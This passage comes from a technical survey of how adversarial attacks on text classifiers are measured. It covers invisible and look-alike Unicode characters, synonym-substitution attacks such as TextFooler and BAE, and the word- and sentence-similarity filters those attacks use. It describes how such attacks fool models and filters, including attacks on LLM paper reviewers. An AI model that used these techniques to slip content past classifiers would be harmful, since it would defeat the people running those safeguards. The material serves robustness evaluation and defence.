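Random deletion shows how this happens. Deleting "now" from "now worth seeing" or "not" from "not worth seeing" leaves the same text, "worth seeing". At a deletion rate of 90%, the changed word disappears nine times out of ten, so the share of positive votes can change by at most ten percentage points. A review with 75% positive votes therefore keeps at least 65% after any one-word substitution, even one that reverses its meaning. Raising the deletion rate strengthens the certificate and makes the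 classifier less sensitive to "not".

How much this matters depends on the task and the length of the text. A single "not" often determines the label of a short review, but seldom determines whether a long email is spam. Abad Rocamora and colleagues found short sentences harder to certify, and suggest that a single character is likely to change the meaning less in a longer text. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the underlying problem, calling edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for attacks that preserve meaning.

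Some older certificates cover only replacements from a list of synonyms. As long as the list is sound, they don't require the classifier to ignore "not". However, they don't cover typos, insertions or deletions.

### Misspellings and decorated letters

Edit counts also mislead when a text changes a great deal but people can still read it. Swapped letters are the best-known case. Michel and colleagues based their letter-swapping attack on a 1981 reading experiment by McCusker, Gough and Bias, which found that swaps inside a word do not greatly affect readers. The attack therefore swapped only neighbouring letters in words of at least four letters, leaving the first and last letters in place.

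Eger, Şahin and colleagues (2019), in *Text Processing Like Humans Do*, went much further, replacing up to 80% of the characters in a sentence with similar-looking ones from the Unicode standard, which assigns a number to every character computers use. They asked six people with native or near-native English to type out the original sentences. The team measured the edit distance between the original and what the reader typed, rather than between the original and the altered text, so the result shows how much information the reader lost.

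The mildest version added an accent or another mark to letters, as in "Mř. Ĉôffêê". Readers recovered 75% of these sentences exactly, compared with 72.5% of the unaltered ones. The marks obviously didn't help, since people also make mistakes when copying clean text, often with quotation marks, and by chance the accented set had more sentences containing them. In the harder versions, a letter could turn into a different one, such as "h" into "b". Even in these versions, with 80% of characters disturbed, readers recovered at least 93% of the characters on average. Numbers were especially hard, presumably because readers can seldom work out a missing digit from the rest of the sentence.

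These results are about legibility, and they say nothing about suspicion. Nobody could overlook the alterations in "Mř. Ĉôffêê".

In *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations*, Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) asked whether a program could predict how legible altered words are. They collected 30,320 judgements from online workers, who saw two altered versions of the same word without the original and said which was easier to read, or that both or neither were legible. For the test words, three people judged each pair. All three agreed on 49.1% of the pairs, two agreed on 43.6%, and 7.3% had no majority.

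The team then tried to predict legibility from just two numbers, the share of letters changed and how far down a list of look-alikes each replacement came. This was right 68% of the time, but its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.665, slightly below the 0.677 for calling every word legible. A text-recognition model, trained on the judgements and given an image of the altered word beside the original, was right 87% of the time, with an F1 score of 0.905. So legibility depends far more on which letters change, and what replaces them, than on how many change.

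The workers saw single words without a sentence around them, so Seth and colleagues regard the results as a lower limit on legibility in context. But the results could also overstate legibility, because the workers only said whether they could read a word and didn't type what they read. Someone who sees "ban" will call it legible, even if the original was "man". The team left out words of fewer than four letters for this reason, since an altered short word can easily be another real word. The typing test by Eger and colleagues would have caught such mistakes.

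### Look-alike and invisible characters

Some alterations really are invisible. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, exploit the fact that software processes the numbers behind the characters while people see only the shapes on the screen. Their four kinds of attack work as follows:

- **Look-alike characters:** the Latin "a" and the Cyrillic "а" have different numbers but usually the same shape. When the team replaced one "a" in "paypal" with the Cyrillic letter, Google Translate's Russian output changed from "PayPal" to the word for "dad".
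- **Invisible characters:** some characters take up no space on the screen. The paper prints what looks like "123" but contains 100 characters, 97 of them invisible.
- **Reordering:** control characters meant for mixing English with Arabic or Hebrew can display "4321" as "1234".
- **Deletion:** the attacker inserts a character followed by a backspace, so neither appears when the text is displayed.

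Boucher and colleagues call a change imperceptible if the displayed text stays the same, or if the difference is too subtle for an average reader to notice in common fonts. Visibility depends on the font because its designer decides whether two letters share a shape. The team checked visibility with one widely available font, GNU Unifont. In many fonts, "rn" looks like "m", although replacing one with the other takes two edits.

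Edit counts are a poor measure of how noticeable attacks that use invisible characters, look-alikes, deletions or reorderings are. "Bad Characters: Imperceptible NLP Attacks" limits the number of injections instead. One injection adds one invisible character, replaces one character with a look-alike, adds two characters in a deletion attack or adds ten in a reordering attack. A limit of five injections can therefore allow five character edits or fifty, and a reader may see none of them. Adding 250 invisible characters to a Google search for "The meaning of life" cut the number of results from about 990 million to zero.

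*Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) describes a test of sending look-alike and invisible characters in text messages over SMS and its successor, RCS. The characters arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

### Cleaning the text before measuring it

Many systems clean up a text before a model processes it, and the measured distance depends on whether one counts edits before or after this step. Unicode's standard normalisation merges different encodings of the same character, such as "é" stored as one character or as an "e" followed by a separate accent. It doesn't turn a Cyrillic "а" into a Latin one or remove zero-width characters. Those changes need extra steps, such as mapping letters with the Unicode Consortium's lists of confusable characters.

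| Change | Distance before cleaning | Distance after cleaning | What a reader sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Cyrillic "а" in "paypal" | 1 | 0, if look-alikes are mapped | Usually nothing |
| 97 invisible characters after "123" | 97 | 0, if they are removed | Nothing |
| "Thank you" to "Ťĥâňk ýôŭ" | 7 | 0, if accents are removed | Marks on nearly every letter |
| "now worth seeing" to "not worth seeing" | 1 | 1 | The opposite advice |

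The third row is based on a failed attack reported by Seth and colleagues. Adding accents had almost no effect on a BERT-based detector of toxic comments, because BERT's tokenizer removed nearly all of them. The reader saw heavily altered text, but the model received "Thank you". A test that reported only the distance before cleaning would make the attack look large and the model look remarkably robust.

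Cleaning can also destroy real differences. Removing accents turns the French word "où" ("where") into "ou" ("or"), and Persian spelling uses one of the zero-width characters. An evaluator should apply the same cleaning as the system under test and report the distance before and after cleaning.

A more general solution is to display the text as an image and have character-recognition software read it back. Boucher and colleagues tried this on 500 altered sentences per attack with an English-to-French translation system. The method stopped all the attacks that used invisible characters, reordering or deletion, and most of those that used look-alikes. The recognition software also misread some ordinary text, which lowered the BLEU score for translations of unaltered sentences by 6.2%.

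Evaluators can also compare images of texts pixel by pixel, but the result depends on the font and size. *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) tested ten people on 300 images that each contained two texts, one drawn as contours and the other as shading. At 512 by 512 pixels, participants read 99.7% of the contour texts and 96.3% of the shaded ones. At 64 by 64 pixels, they read none of the contour texts but 98.7% of the shaded ones. A pixel comparison would therefore have to use the size at which people will read the text. It would show no difference for the 97 invisible characters, and usually none for the Cyrillic "а", which matches what readers see. But it would also show only a small difference between "now" and "not", because only one letter changes.

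## Filtering replacement words by similarity

Replacing "film" with either "movie" or "soup" counts as one word edit, so word-substitution attacks also need some test of meaning. Most attacks list candidate replacements for each target word and drop those that fail a filter, usually a minimum cosine similarity between the vectors of the original word and the replacement.

### Why opposites end up close together

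"Expensive" and "inexpensive" appear in much the same sentences, as do "good" and "bad", so each pair gets similar vectors. In *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) listed the nearest neighbours of three words in GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors from 2014, before and after a repair they named counter-fitting.

| Word | Neighbours before | Neighbours after |
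|---|---|---|
| east | west, north, south, southeast, northeast | eastward, eastern, easterly |
| expensive | pricey, cheaper, costly, overpriced, inexpensive | costly, pricy, overpriced, pricey, afford |
| British | American, Australian, Britain, European, England | Brits, London, BBC, UK, Britain |

With the original vectors, an attack looking for a synonym of "expensive" could have picked "inexpensive".

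Counter-fitting adjusts trained word vectors using 12,802 pairs of antonyms and 31,828 pairs of synonyms. It measures the distance between two vectors as *d*(*u*, *v*) = 1 − cos(*u*, *v*), which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at a right angle. The adjustment reduces the sum of three penalties. In the formulas, a prime marks an adjusted vector.

The antonym penalty covers all pairs in the antonym list *A*:

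$$AR = \sum_{(u,w) \in A} \max\big(0,\; 1 - d(u', w')\big)$$

Since 1 − *d* is the cosine, each pair with a positive cosine adds that cosine to the total. If "expensive" and "cheaper" start at a cosine of 0.7, they add 0.7, and they add nothing once their vectors are at a right angle.

The synonym penalty covers the synonym list *S*:

$$SA = \sum_{(u,w) \in S} d(u', w')$$

A pair of synonyms with a cosine similarity of 0.6 receives a penalty of 0.4, and the penalty is zero only when both vectors point in the same direction.

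These two penalties alone would drag the listed words away from neighbours that are on neither list. The preservation penalty limits this. For each word *i*, it looks at the set *N*(*i*) of words that started within a distance of 0.2:

$$VSP = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \max\big(0,\; d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j)\big)$$

Two neighbours that start 0.15 apart and end up 0.25 apart add a penalty of 0.10, while neighbours that move closer together add none. Mrkšić and colleagues weighted the three penalties equally, and the whole procedure took less than two minutes on a laptop.

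On SimLex-999, a collection of word pairs that people had ranked by similarity of meaning, counter-fitting raised GloVe's correlation with the human ranking from 0.41 to 0.58. It raised the correlation for Paragram, a set of vectors already trained on paraphrases, from 0.69 to 0.74. A typical individual annotator reached 0.78.

Even after counter-fitting, "dinner" and "breakfast" came out as too similar, as did "groom" and "bride". The neighbours in the table also include words that are related but not interchangeable, such as "British" and "BBC". *Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) proposes a successor called Attract-Repel, because counter-fitting moves pairs of words together or apart regardless of where this leaves them relative to other words. The best-known attacks on text nevertheless use counter-fitted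 vectors.

### Where the candidates come from

Attacks get their candidates from three main sources, and each source tends to produce a different kind of error.

| Source | What it supplies | Attacks that use it | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | The nearest words in the vector space | GeneticAttack (2018), TextFooler (2019) | A related word that doesn't fit: "some clever bits" becomes "some clever smithereens" |
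| WordNet, a database of English words and their senses | Listed synonyms | PWWS (2019) | The wrong sense: "I highly recommend it" becomes "I highly urge it" |
| A masked language model | Words that are likely in that position | BERT-Attack (2020), BAE (2020) | A word that fits but means something else: "I like the cat" becomes "I like the dog" |

An attacker using word vectors has to decide how many neighbours to consider. Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, used eight for GeneticAttack. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, used 50 for TextFooler and acknowledged that a longer list offers more variety but lower similarity.

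WordNet's synonyms can also be wrong in context, even though people compiled them, because many words have several senses. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) gives the example of "recommend". In a film review it means expressing a good opinion, and WordNet's only synonym for that sense is "commend". A travel agent who recommends staying at home is using another sense, with the synonyms "urge" and "advocate". PWWS pools the synonyms of all senses. Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 replacements that PWWS had made in news items and found that 75.4% came from the wrong sense and only 20.2% from the right one. They used a program to decide which sense each original word had, and such programs make mistakes, so the exact split is uncertain, but the gap is large.

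A masked language model takes the sentence into account, but it predicts which words are plausible in a given position, and the opposite of a word is often just as plausible. *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma et al., 2020) tries to reduce this problem by leaving the original word in place instead of masking it, so that the model's predictions also depend on that word. When attacking review classifiers, it also removes known antonyms from the candidate replacements, because BERT does not distinguish antonyms from synonyms.

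Chiang and Lee also looked at what the candidate lists contain before any filtering. They took words that TextFooler had replaced in news items, collected 30 candidates for each, and sorted the candidates using WordNet. The table shows the average number of each kind.

| Source of 30 candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, wrong sense | Antonyms | Other forms of the word | Everything else |
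|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter-fitted vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT, word blanked out | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |
| BERT, word left in place | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 1.19 | 27.99 |

Leaving the original word in place helps, but even then only about one list in seven would contain a synonym in the right sense, if no list had more than one. The last column probably makes the lists look somewhat worse than they are, because it includes every word that WordNet doesn't connect with the original, and nobody asked readers whether some of those words were acceptable replacements.

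### Parts of speech and stop words

A word with a similar meaning may not fit the grammar of the sentence, so TextFooler keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word. GeneticAttack instead uses a language model to rank its candidates by how well they fit the surrounding words, and keeps the best four.

Most attacks also leave stop words (very common words such as "the" and "when") unchanged. Jin and colleagues do this to keep sentences grammatical, but the filter also protects meaning. Their list includes both "now" and "not", so TextFooler can't turn "now worth seeing" into "not worth seeing".

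These filters let some ungrammatical replacements through. Morris and colleagues give the example of a review in which TextFooler changed "which forces us to confront what's possible" to "which vigour we to confronted what's possible". "Forces" could become "vigour" because the version of TextFooler in *TextAttack* (2020), an open-source library of attacks, lets nouns and verbs replace each other. "Us" could become "we" because "us" is missing from the list of stop words. "Confront" and "confronted" are both verbs, so the filter allowed the change of tense.

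Another review called a film "always watchable yet hardly memorable". "Hardly" isn't on the list either, and TextFooler replaced it with "just". The two words can mean nearly the same thing, as in "they had hardly arrived", but in the review the replacement removes the criticism. BERT's label changed from negative to positive, and many readers would probably also label the altered review positive.

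### Converting one cut-off into another

Some attacks set a minimum cosine similarity and others a maximum distance, but it is easy to convert between the two if all vectors have length 1. Counter-fitted vectors usually do. The squared distance between *u* and *v* is then

$$\|u - v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 - 2\,(u \cdot v) + \|v\|^2 = 1 - 2\cos(u,v) + 1 = 2 - 2\cos(u, v)$$

In the toy example from the first section, "film" was (3, 4) and "movie" was (4, 3), and their cosine similarity was 0.96. Dividing each vector by its length of 5 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance between these is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, which equals 2 − 2 × 0.96. The squared distance between the original vectors is 2, so the formula works only for vectors of length 1.

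| Setting | Minimum cosine | Maximum squared distance | Maximum distance | Widest angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, released code | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 60° |
| TextFooler, as the paper describes it | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.775 | 46° |
| GeneticAttack, TextAttack version | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.707 | 41° |
| GeneticAttack, as the paper describes it | 0.875 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 29° |
| Stricter TextFooler by Morris and colleagues | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.447 | 26° |

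For vectors of length 1, a greater distance always means a lower cosine, so both measures put the candidates in the same order. With matching cut-offs, they also accept the same candidates, so switching to cosine can't improve the results. Alzantot and colleagues chose distance because they saw no noticeable improvement with cosine.

Two attacks in the table have two rows each because the papers and the code use different thresholds. Jin and colleagues report a minimum cosine of 0.7 for TextFooler, but according to a comment in TextAttack's code, the released program uses 0.5. For GeneticAttack, Alzantot and colleagues give the threshold as a Euclidean distance of 0.5, which would be a cosine of 0.875. TextAttack applies 0.5 to the squared distance instead, which gives a cosine of 0.75. Morris and colleagues also use 0.75.

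TextAttack's code adds to the confusion by calling this quantity "MSE", for mean squared error, although the function that computes it adds up the squared differences without dividing by their number. If it did divide, every word would pass a limit of 0.5, because two vectors of length 1 have a squared distance of at most 4, and dividing that by their 300 dimensions gives about 0.013.

TextFooler's limit of 0.5 is thus much looser than GeneticAttack's limit of 0.5. It admits words up to 60 degrees away instead of 41, and it draws on 50 neighbours instead of eight. A looser filter makes it easier to fool a model, so comparisons of the two attacks need to take this difference into account.

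### What a cosine cut-off can and can't remove

Chiang and Lee tested whether a cosine similarity cut-off can separate synonyms in the right sense from various kinds of bad replacement. They scored each comparison by the area under the precision–recall curve. They say a perfect filter scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Bad replacement | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
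| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms in the wrong sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

The filter works well against antonyms and unrelated words. The antonym result is partly circular, however, because the test took its antonyms from WordNet, and counter-fitting had already used WordNet's antonyms to push the vectors of opposite words apart.

Replacements that match the wrong sense of a word are much harder to filter out because each word has only one vector. "Recommend" has the same vector in a film review as in travel advice, so its similarity to "urge" is the same in both. Other forms of a word score below 0.5 because they tend to be closer to the original than synonyms are. Raising the cut-off therefore favours changes like "film" to "films", and Chiang and Lee point out that most such changes are ungrammatical.

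The filter can only compare words that have vectors, and TextAttack's word filter accepts words without one by default. This doesn't affect TextFooler, which takes its candidates from the vectors themselves, but candidates from WordNet or a language model may have no vector and so pass unchecked.

### How people rated the replacements

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, asked people to judge individual word replacements. They ran four attacks against BERT models that classified news items and Yelp reviews, and took 100 pairs of original and replacement words from each attack. Ten online workers saw each pair without any surrounding text and rated whether the swap would generally preserve the meaning of a sentence, from 1 ("strongly disagree") through 4 ("neutral") to 7 ("strongly agree").

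For another 100 pairs per attack, workers saw 11-word windows of the original and altered text, one above the other, with the changed word highlighted. The claim was now "In general, the change preserves the meaning of the text fragment."

| Attack | Average, alone | Average, in context | Rated above 5, alone | Rated above 5, in context | Rated above 6, alone | Rated above 6, in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
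| TextFooler | 3.88 | 3.47 | 22% | 24% | 7% | 12% |
| PWWS | 3.83 | 2.70 | 21% | 13% | 6% | 6% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.27 | 2.55 | 4% | 7% | 4% | 3% |
| BAE | 1.64 | 1.85 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 2% |

A score of 5 means "somewhat agree". No attack averaged even a neutral 4, with or without context. From these ratings, Hauser and colleagues estimate that 96 to 99% of the successful attacks don't preserve meaning.

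PWWS scores about as well as TextFooler when the words are shown alone, but its average falls by more than a point when they are shown in context. Someone who sees only "recommend" and "urge" can think of a sentence where either would fit, but "urge" doesn't fit in "I highly urge it." The two averages come from different sets of 100 pairs, so chance may account for some of the difference, but one would expect a fall this large if most of PWWS's synonyms have the wrong sense.

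The two attacks that use a language model did slightly better in context, perhaps because their words at least fit the sentence, but they were still far behind. Hauser and colleagues conclude that a list of 48 or 50 predictions from a masked language model is unusable without a filter on word similarity. When they added TextFooler's minimum cosine similarity of 0.5 to the other three attacks, the success rate on news items fell from 65% to 16% for PWWS, from 79% to 21% for BERT-Attack and from 14% to 0.3% for BAE. Most of these attacks' successes therefore depended on words that fail even a lenient filter.

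Getting people to judge meaning rather than fit is difficult. In a trial run, many workers agreed that "good" and "bad" were interchangeable, a confusion also found in ordinary word vectors. The team added a note explaining that the question was not whether both words could appear in the same context. They also mixed in test pairs such as "sofa" and "couch", and rejected the work of people who answered these strangely.

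Cosine similarity predicted the ratings. Hauser and colleagues grouped the 400 pairs shown in context by cosine, in steps of 0.05, and calculated the share of each group with an average rating of at least 5. That share rose strongly with the cosine. It also rose with the similarity of the whole sentences, and the analysis doesn't separate the two effects.

The filter is informative, but no cut-off cleanly separates good replacements from bad ones. Workers approved some replacements with fairly low cosines, and the minimum of 0.9 that Morris and colleagues took from a survey of word pairs would discard them. A low cut-off has a worse problem, because attacks tend to choose words near the limit, so those words largely determine the quality of the altered texts.

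### The words people choose

The words people choose when they write adversarial text themselves give some idea of what a careful attack would look like. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) analyses 170 film reviews in which 43 online workers had replaced words to fool RoBERTa. The workers could see which words influenced the model most. Four programs had attacked the same model, including SememePSO, which looks for words that share basic units of meaning. The analysis covers only altered reviews that other people still gave the original label.

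The similarities in the table are 1 minus the cosine distances that Mozes and colleagues report. The next column gives the typical ratio between the original word's frequency and its replacement's, calculated from the paper's average differences in log frequency. The last column gives the share of replacements that appear in a list of words with positive or negative sentiment.

| Who chose the words | Average cosine similarity | How much more common the original word was | Replacements with a sentiment |
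|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.53 | 1.8 times | 20.7% |
| GeneticAttack | 0.56 | 4.5 times | 14.3% |
| TextFooler | 0.43 | 12 times | 14.2% |
| SememePSO | 0.34 | 11 times | 20.8% |
| BAE | 0.31 | 7.4 times | 4.3% |

People chose closer substitutes than every program except GeneticAttack, and they also chose more familiar words. Programs often make changes like "annoying" to "galling". A cosine filter accepts this change because the meanings are close, but the rarer word may stand out to a reader. BAE usually replaced words with ones that had no sentiment, which is a poor way to preserve a review's meaning.

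Workers who altered reviews to fool the model tended to fail when their replacements were more similar to the original words. The average similarity was 0.48 when they succeeded and 0.56 when they failed. The data cover only one kind of text, and nobody recorded how good the workers' English was.

TextFooler's figure of 0.43 is below the minimum similarity of 0.5 that the attack is supposed to enforce, and GeneticAttack's 0.56 is below its minimum of 0.75. This may be because Mozes and colleagues measured similarity with counter-fitted GloVe vectors, while TextAttack's versions of the attacks use counter-fitted Paragram vectors. If so, a cut-off chosen for one set of vectors can't simply be reused with another.

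### Recent attacks

The sources of candidate words have changed little. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) takes synonyms from WordNet, also tries a masked language model, and uses a sentence encoder to measure how much of the original meaning is kept. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) presents a new genetic attack that finds replacements with GloVe vectors.

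Synonym swaps can still be hard to find in a long document. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) describes attacks on language models that review scientific papers, and reports that annotators with experience of academic writing had difficulty locating synonym swaps even when they knew the paper had been altered. This is consistent with the low ratings that Hauser and colleagues collected, because their workers saw the original and the change side by side.

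The closest recent test of cosine cut-offs, *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), applies them to whole queries rather than single words. It uses a minimum cosine during the search as a filter that takes little compute, then applies a stricter test that requires the original and altered queries to imply each other. With cut-offs of 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, an attack on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, succeeded every time, but the stricter test rejected 93%, 86% and 93% of the altered queries. These percentages appear to come from only about 15 queries each, so the differences between them mean little. At 0.99 the attack succeeded less often, but a much larger share of its successes passed the stricter test.

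## Filtering whole sentences by similarity of meaning

A word filter gives "recommend" and "urge" the same similarity score in every sentence, whether or not the swap fits. It also checks each swap separately, so it can't detect when several acceptable swaps together change the message. Many attacks therefore add a second filter that compares whole sentences or passages, usually with a sentence encoder.

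### How an encoder turns a sentence into a vector

The best-known attacks of 2019 and 2020 used Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE). Cer, Yang and colleagues (2018) describe two versions in *Universal Sentence Encoder*, and both turn an English text into a vector of 512 numbers.

The transformer version computes a vector for each word that depends on the words around it, then sums these vectors and divides by the square root of the number of words. The averaging version looks up a stored vector for each word and each pair of neighbouring words, so "not good" can have its own vector. It then averages these vectors and passes the result through a small network. The averaging version is much faster on long texts but less accurate. On a standard collection of sentence pairs, its similarity scores had a correlation of 0.719 with human ratings, against 0.782 for the transformer version.

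Google trained both versions partly on ordinary web text, with tasks such as relating a sentence to its neighbours and a message to its reply. "The film was good" and "the film was bad" can have much the same neighbours, so this training presumably places some opposites close together, as it does with single words. The training data also included sentence pairs that people had labelled contradictory, which should help to separate opposites.

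BERT can serve as a sentence encoder too. Sentence-BERT, from 2019, averages BERT's token vectors after further training that moves the vectors of sentences with similar meanings closer together. More recent encoders such as BGE, E5 and GTE work in broadly the same way but are trained on far more data.

### Cosine and angular similarity

Most studies compare two sentence vectors by their cosine. Cer and colleagues instead convert the cosine to an angle, because this agreed better with human ratings on average:

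$$\text{sim}(u, v) = 1 - \frac{\arccos(\cos(u, v))}{\pi}$$

Cosine and angular similarity use different scales. Two vectors at a right angle have a cosine of 0 but an angular similarity of 0.5. An angular similarity *s* corresponds to a cosine of cos(π(1 − *s*)), with the angle in radians. For example, an angular similarity of 0.841 corresponds to an angle of 0.5 radians, or 28.6 degrees, and therefore to a cosine of 0.878.

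A filter works the same on either scale if the cut-off is converted, as with distance and cosine for single words. A researcher who copies a cut-off of 0.841 from one paper and applies it directly to cosines gets a looser filter than the original.

### BERTScore and BLEURT

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) designed *BERTScore* to compare machine-written text with a human reference. In work on adversarial text, the original serves as the reference. The score keeps one vector per token, rather than summarising the whole sentence in a single vector, and matches the tokens of the two texts.

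The program computes the cosine between every token of the original and every token of the altered text. Each token then gets the score of its best match in the other text. Here is a toy example with invented cosines for "skip the film" and "don't see the movie":

| | don't | see | the | movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **skip** | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **the** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| **film** | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

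Recall *R* averages the highest value in each row, and precision *P* averages the highest value in each column. With vectors scaled to length 1, the cosine is just the dot product. If the original has the token vectors *a*<sub>1</sub> to *a*<sub>m</sub> and the altered text has *b*<sub>1</sub> to *b*<sub>n</sub>, the formulas are:

$$R = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{j} \, (a_i \cdot b_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \max_{i} \, (a_i \cdot b_j) \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

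In the example, recall is (0.6 + 0.9 + 0.9)/3 = 0.80 and precision is (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9)/4 = 0.725, which gives an *F* of 0.76. BLEU would count only one matching word, "the".

BERTScore can also give rare words more weight. A word's weight is the negative log of the share of reference sentences that contain it, so "the" counts for little. The same rule also reduces the weight of "not", which is a drawback in a filter meant to preserve meaning.

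Raw BERTScores fall in a narrow range, so they look higher than they should. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired a million random sentences to find the average score *b* of unrelated texts, and rescaled each score to (*score* − *b*)/(1 − *b*). If *b* were 0.85, a raw score of 0.97 would become 0.80 and a raw score of 0.91 would become 0.40. Rescaling doesn't change the order of the texts, but it turns a cut-off of 0.9 from lenient to strict.

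The score also depends on the language model. Zhang and colleagues used a large version of RoBERTa for English, while TextAttack's BERTScore constraint uses a small version of BERT by default.

BLEURT, which Google researchers published in 2020, learns to produce the score directly. BERT reads both texts together and produces one vector *v* for the pair, and a final layer turns *v* into the score, *w* · *v* + *b*. The researchers first trained it on millions of Wikipedia sentences paired with artificially altered versions, and then on human ratings of machine translations. Because the model sees both texts at once, it can in principle learn how much a missing "not" matters. But its scores have no fixed meaning outside the version that produced them. Zhang and colleagues also warn that metrics trained on human ratings may work poorly on new kinds of text, and adversarial text is a new kind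 for a model trained on translations.

### Where the cut-offs came from

Jin and colleagues gave TextFooler a sentence filter with a threshold of 0.5. According to a comment in TextAttack's code, they meant to compute angular similarity but forgot to divide the angle by π. Their program therefore accepted a text only if 1 minus the angle in radians was at least 0.5, so the angle could be at most 0.5 radians, or about 29 degrees. TextAttack sets the same limit on the correct scale with a threshold of 1 − 0.5/π, or about 0.841. The mistake made the filter much stricter, because a true angular similarity of 0.5 would have allowed any angle up to 90 degrees.

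BAE reused TextFooler's code, and its paper states a minimum cosine of 0.8. TextAttack again corrects for the missing π, which gives a threshold of 1 − 0.2/π, or 0.936. This threshold is an angular similarity, equivalent to a cosine of 0.980, but TextAttack's code applies it to the cosine. Most later studies have run this version of BAE, with a minimum cosine of 0.936.

BERT-Attack's cut-off varied by dataset. One of its authors told TextAttack's developers that the team used 0.4 to 0.7 for film reviews and 0 to 0.2 for a dataset of sentence pairs, and called the USE score "not a golden metric". The developers chose 0.2 for every dataset. The table also includes TextAttack's version of CLARE, a 2020 attack that can insert and merge words as well as replace them.

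| Attack in TextAttack | Minimum cosine | Same limit as angular similarity | Widest angle | Text compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | 0.2 | 0.564 | 78.5° | The whole text |
| CLARE | 0.7 | 0.747 | 45.6° | 15 words around the change |
| TextFooler | 0.878 | 0.841 | 28.6° | 15 words around the change |
| BAE | 0.936 | 0.886 | 20.6° | 15 words around the change |

Hauser and colleagues compared BERT-Attack, TextFooler and BAE at sentence-similarity thresholds of 0.2, 0.878 and 0.936, respectively. People rated BAE's replacements lowest for preserving meaning, even though BAE had the strictest threshold. BAE has no word filter, and a strict sentence filter evidently doesn't make up for that.

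The last column of the table matters as much as the numbers. TextAttack's filter can compare just the same window of words from each text instead of the whole texts. For TextFooler, BAE and CLARE, it also gives any text shorter than 15 words a perfect score without comparing it to the original. The ten-word film review from the first section would therefore pass TextFooler's sentence filter with "soup" in place of "film", and only the word filter could reject the change.

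TextFooler's filter also compares each new version with the one before it rather than with the original sentence. A sentence of exactly 15 words fits in one window, and the filter lets each swap turn its vector by up to 28.6 degrees. In the worst case, three swaps could turn it by 86 degrees, leaving a cosine of 0.07 with the original even though every swap passed the filter. BAE used the same step-by-step comparison, but TextAttack's version compares with the original sentence.

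### Why long texts score higher

Similarity scores also depend on length, as a simplified encoder shows. Suppose that it averages word vectors, that each vector has length 1, and that the vectors of different words are at right angles. A text of *n* different words then has a sum of length √*n*. If an attack replaces one word with any word that isn't already in the text, the two texts still share *n* − 1 words, so the dot product of the two sums is *n* − 1:

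$$\cos = \frac{n - 1}{\sqrt{n} \cdot \sqrt{n}} = \frac{n - 1}{n}$$

Dividing the sums by *n* or by √*n* doesn't change this result, because cosine similarity doesn't depend on the length of the vectors. *Learning Semantic Textual Similarity from Conversations* (2018) also divides by √*n* in an averaging encoder.

| Words in the text | Cosine after one arbitrary swap | Arbitrary swaps allowed at a minimum of 0.878 |
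|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.933 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 2 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 6 |
| 200 | 0.995 | 24 |

In this simplified case, *k* swaps give a cosine of (*n* − *k*)/*n*. This is 1 minus the perturbation rate, so the encoder provides no more information than counting the swapped words.

Real word vectors aren't all at right angles, so a synonym should score higher than an unrelated word. If the new word has a cosine of *c* with the old one and is still at right angles to the others, the similarity between the two sentences is (*n* − 1 + *c*)/*n*. In a 20-word sentence, a close synonym (*c* = 0.96) gives 0.998, an opposite (*c* = 0.7) gives 0.985, and an unrelated word (*c* = 0) gives 0.95. In a 200-word text, all three score between 0.995 and 1, so they would all pass the 0.98 threshold that Morris and colleagues took from a survey of readers.

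The formula suggests that some attacks' sentence filters do very little. BERT-Attack may change at most 40% of the words, which leaves a cosine of at least 0.6, so its minimum of 0.2 would never reject anything. In TextFooler's 15-word window, one arbitrary word swap gives a cosine of 0.933 and passes. The next swap passes too, because the filter compares each version with the previous one. BAE's minimum of 0.936 would narrowly reject such a swap.

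Windows solve part of the problem by making a swap in a 200-word review affect the score as much as one in a 15-word sentence. Real encoders are less predictable than this one, since each word can affect the vectors of the others. The scores contain some information about meaning, since they rose with the human ratings in the previous section.

### Tests with reversed meanings

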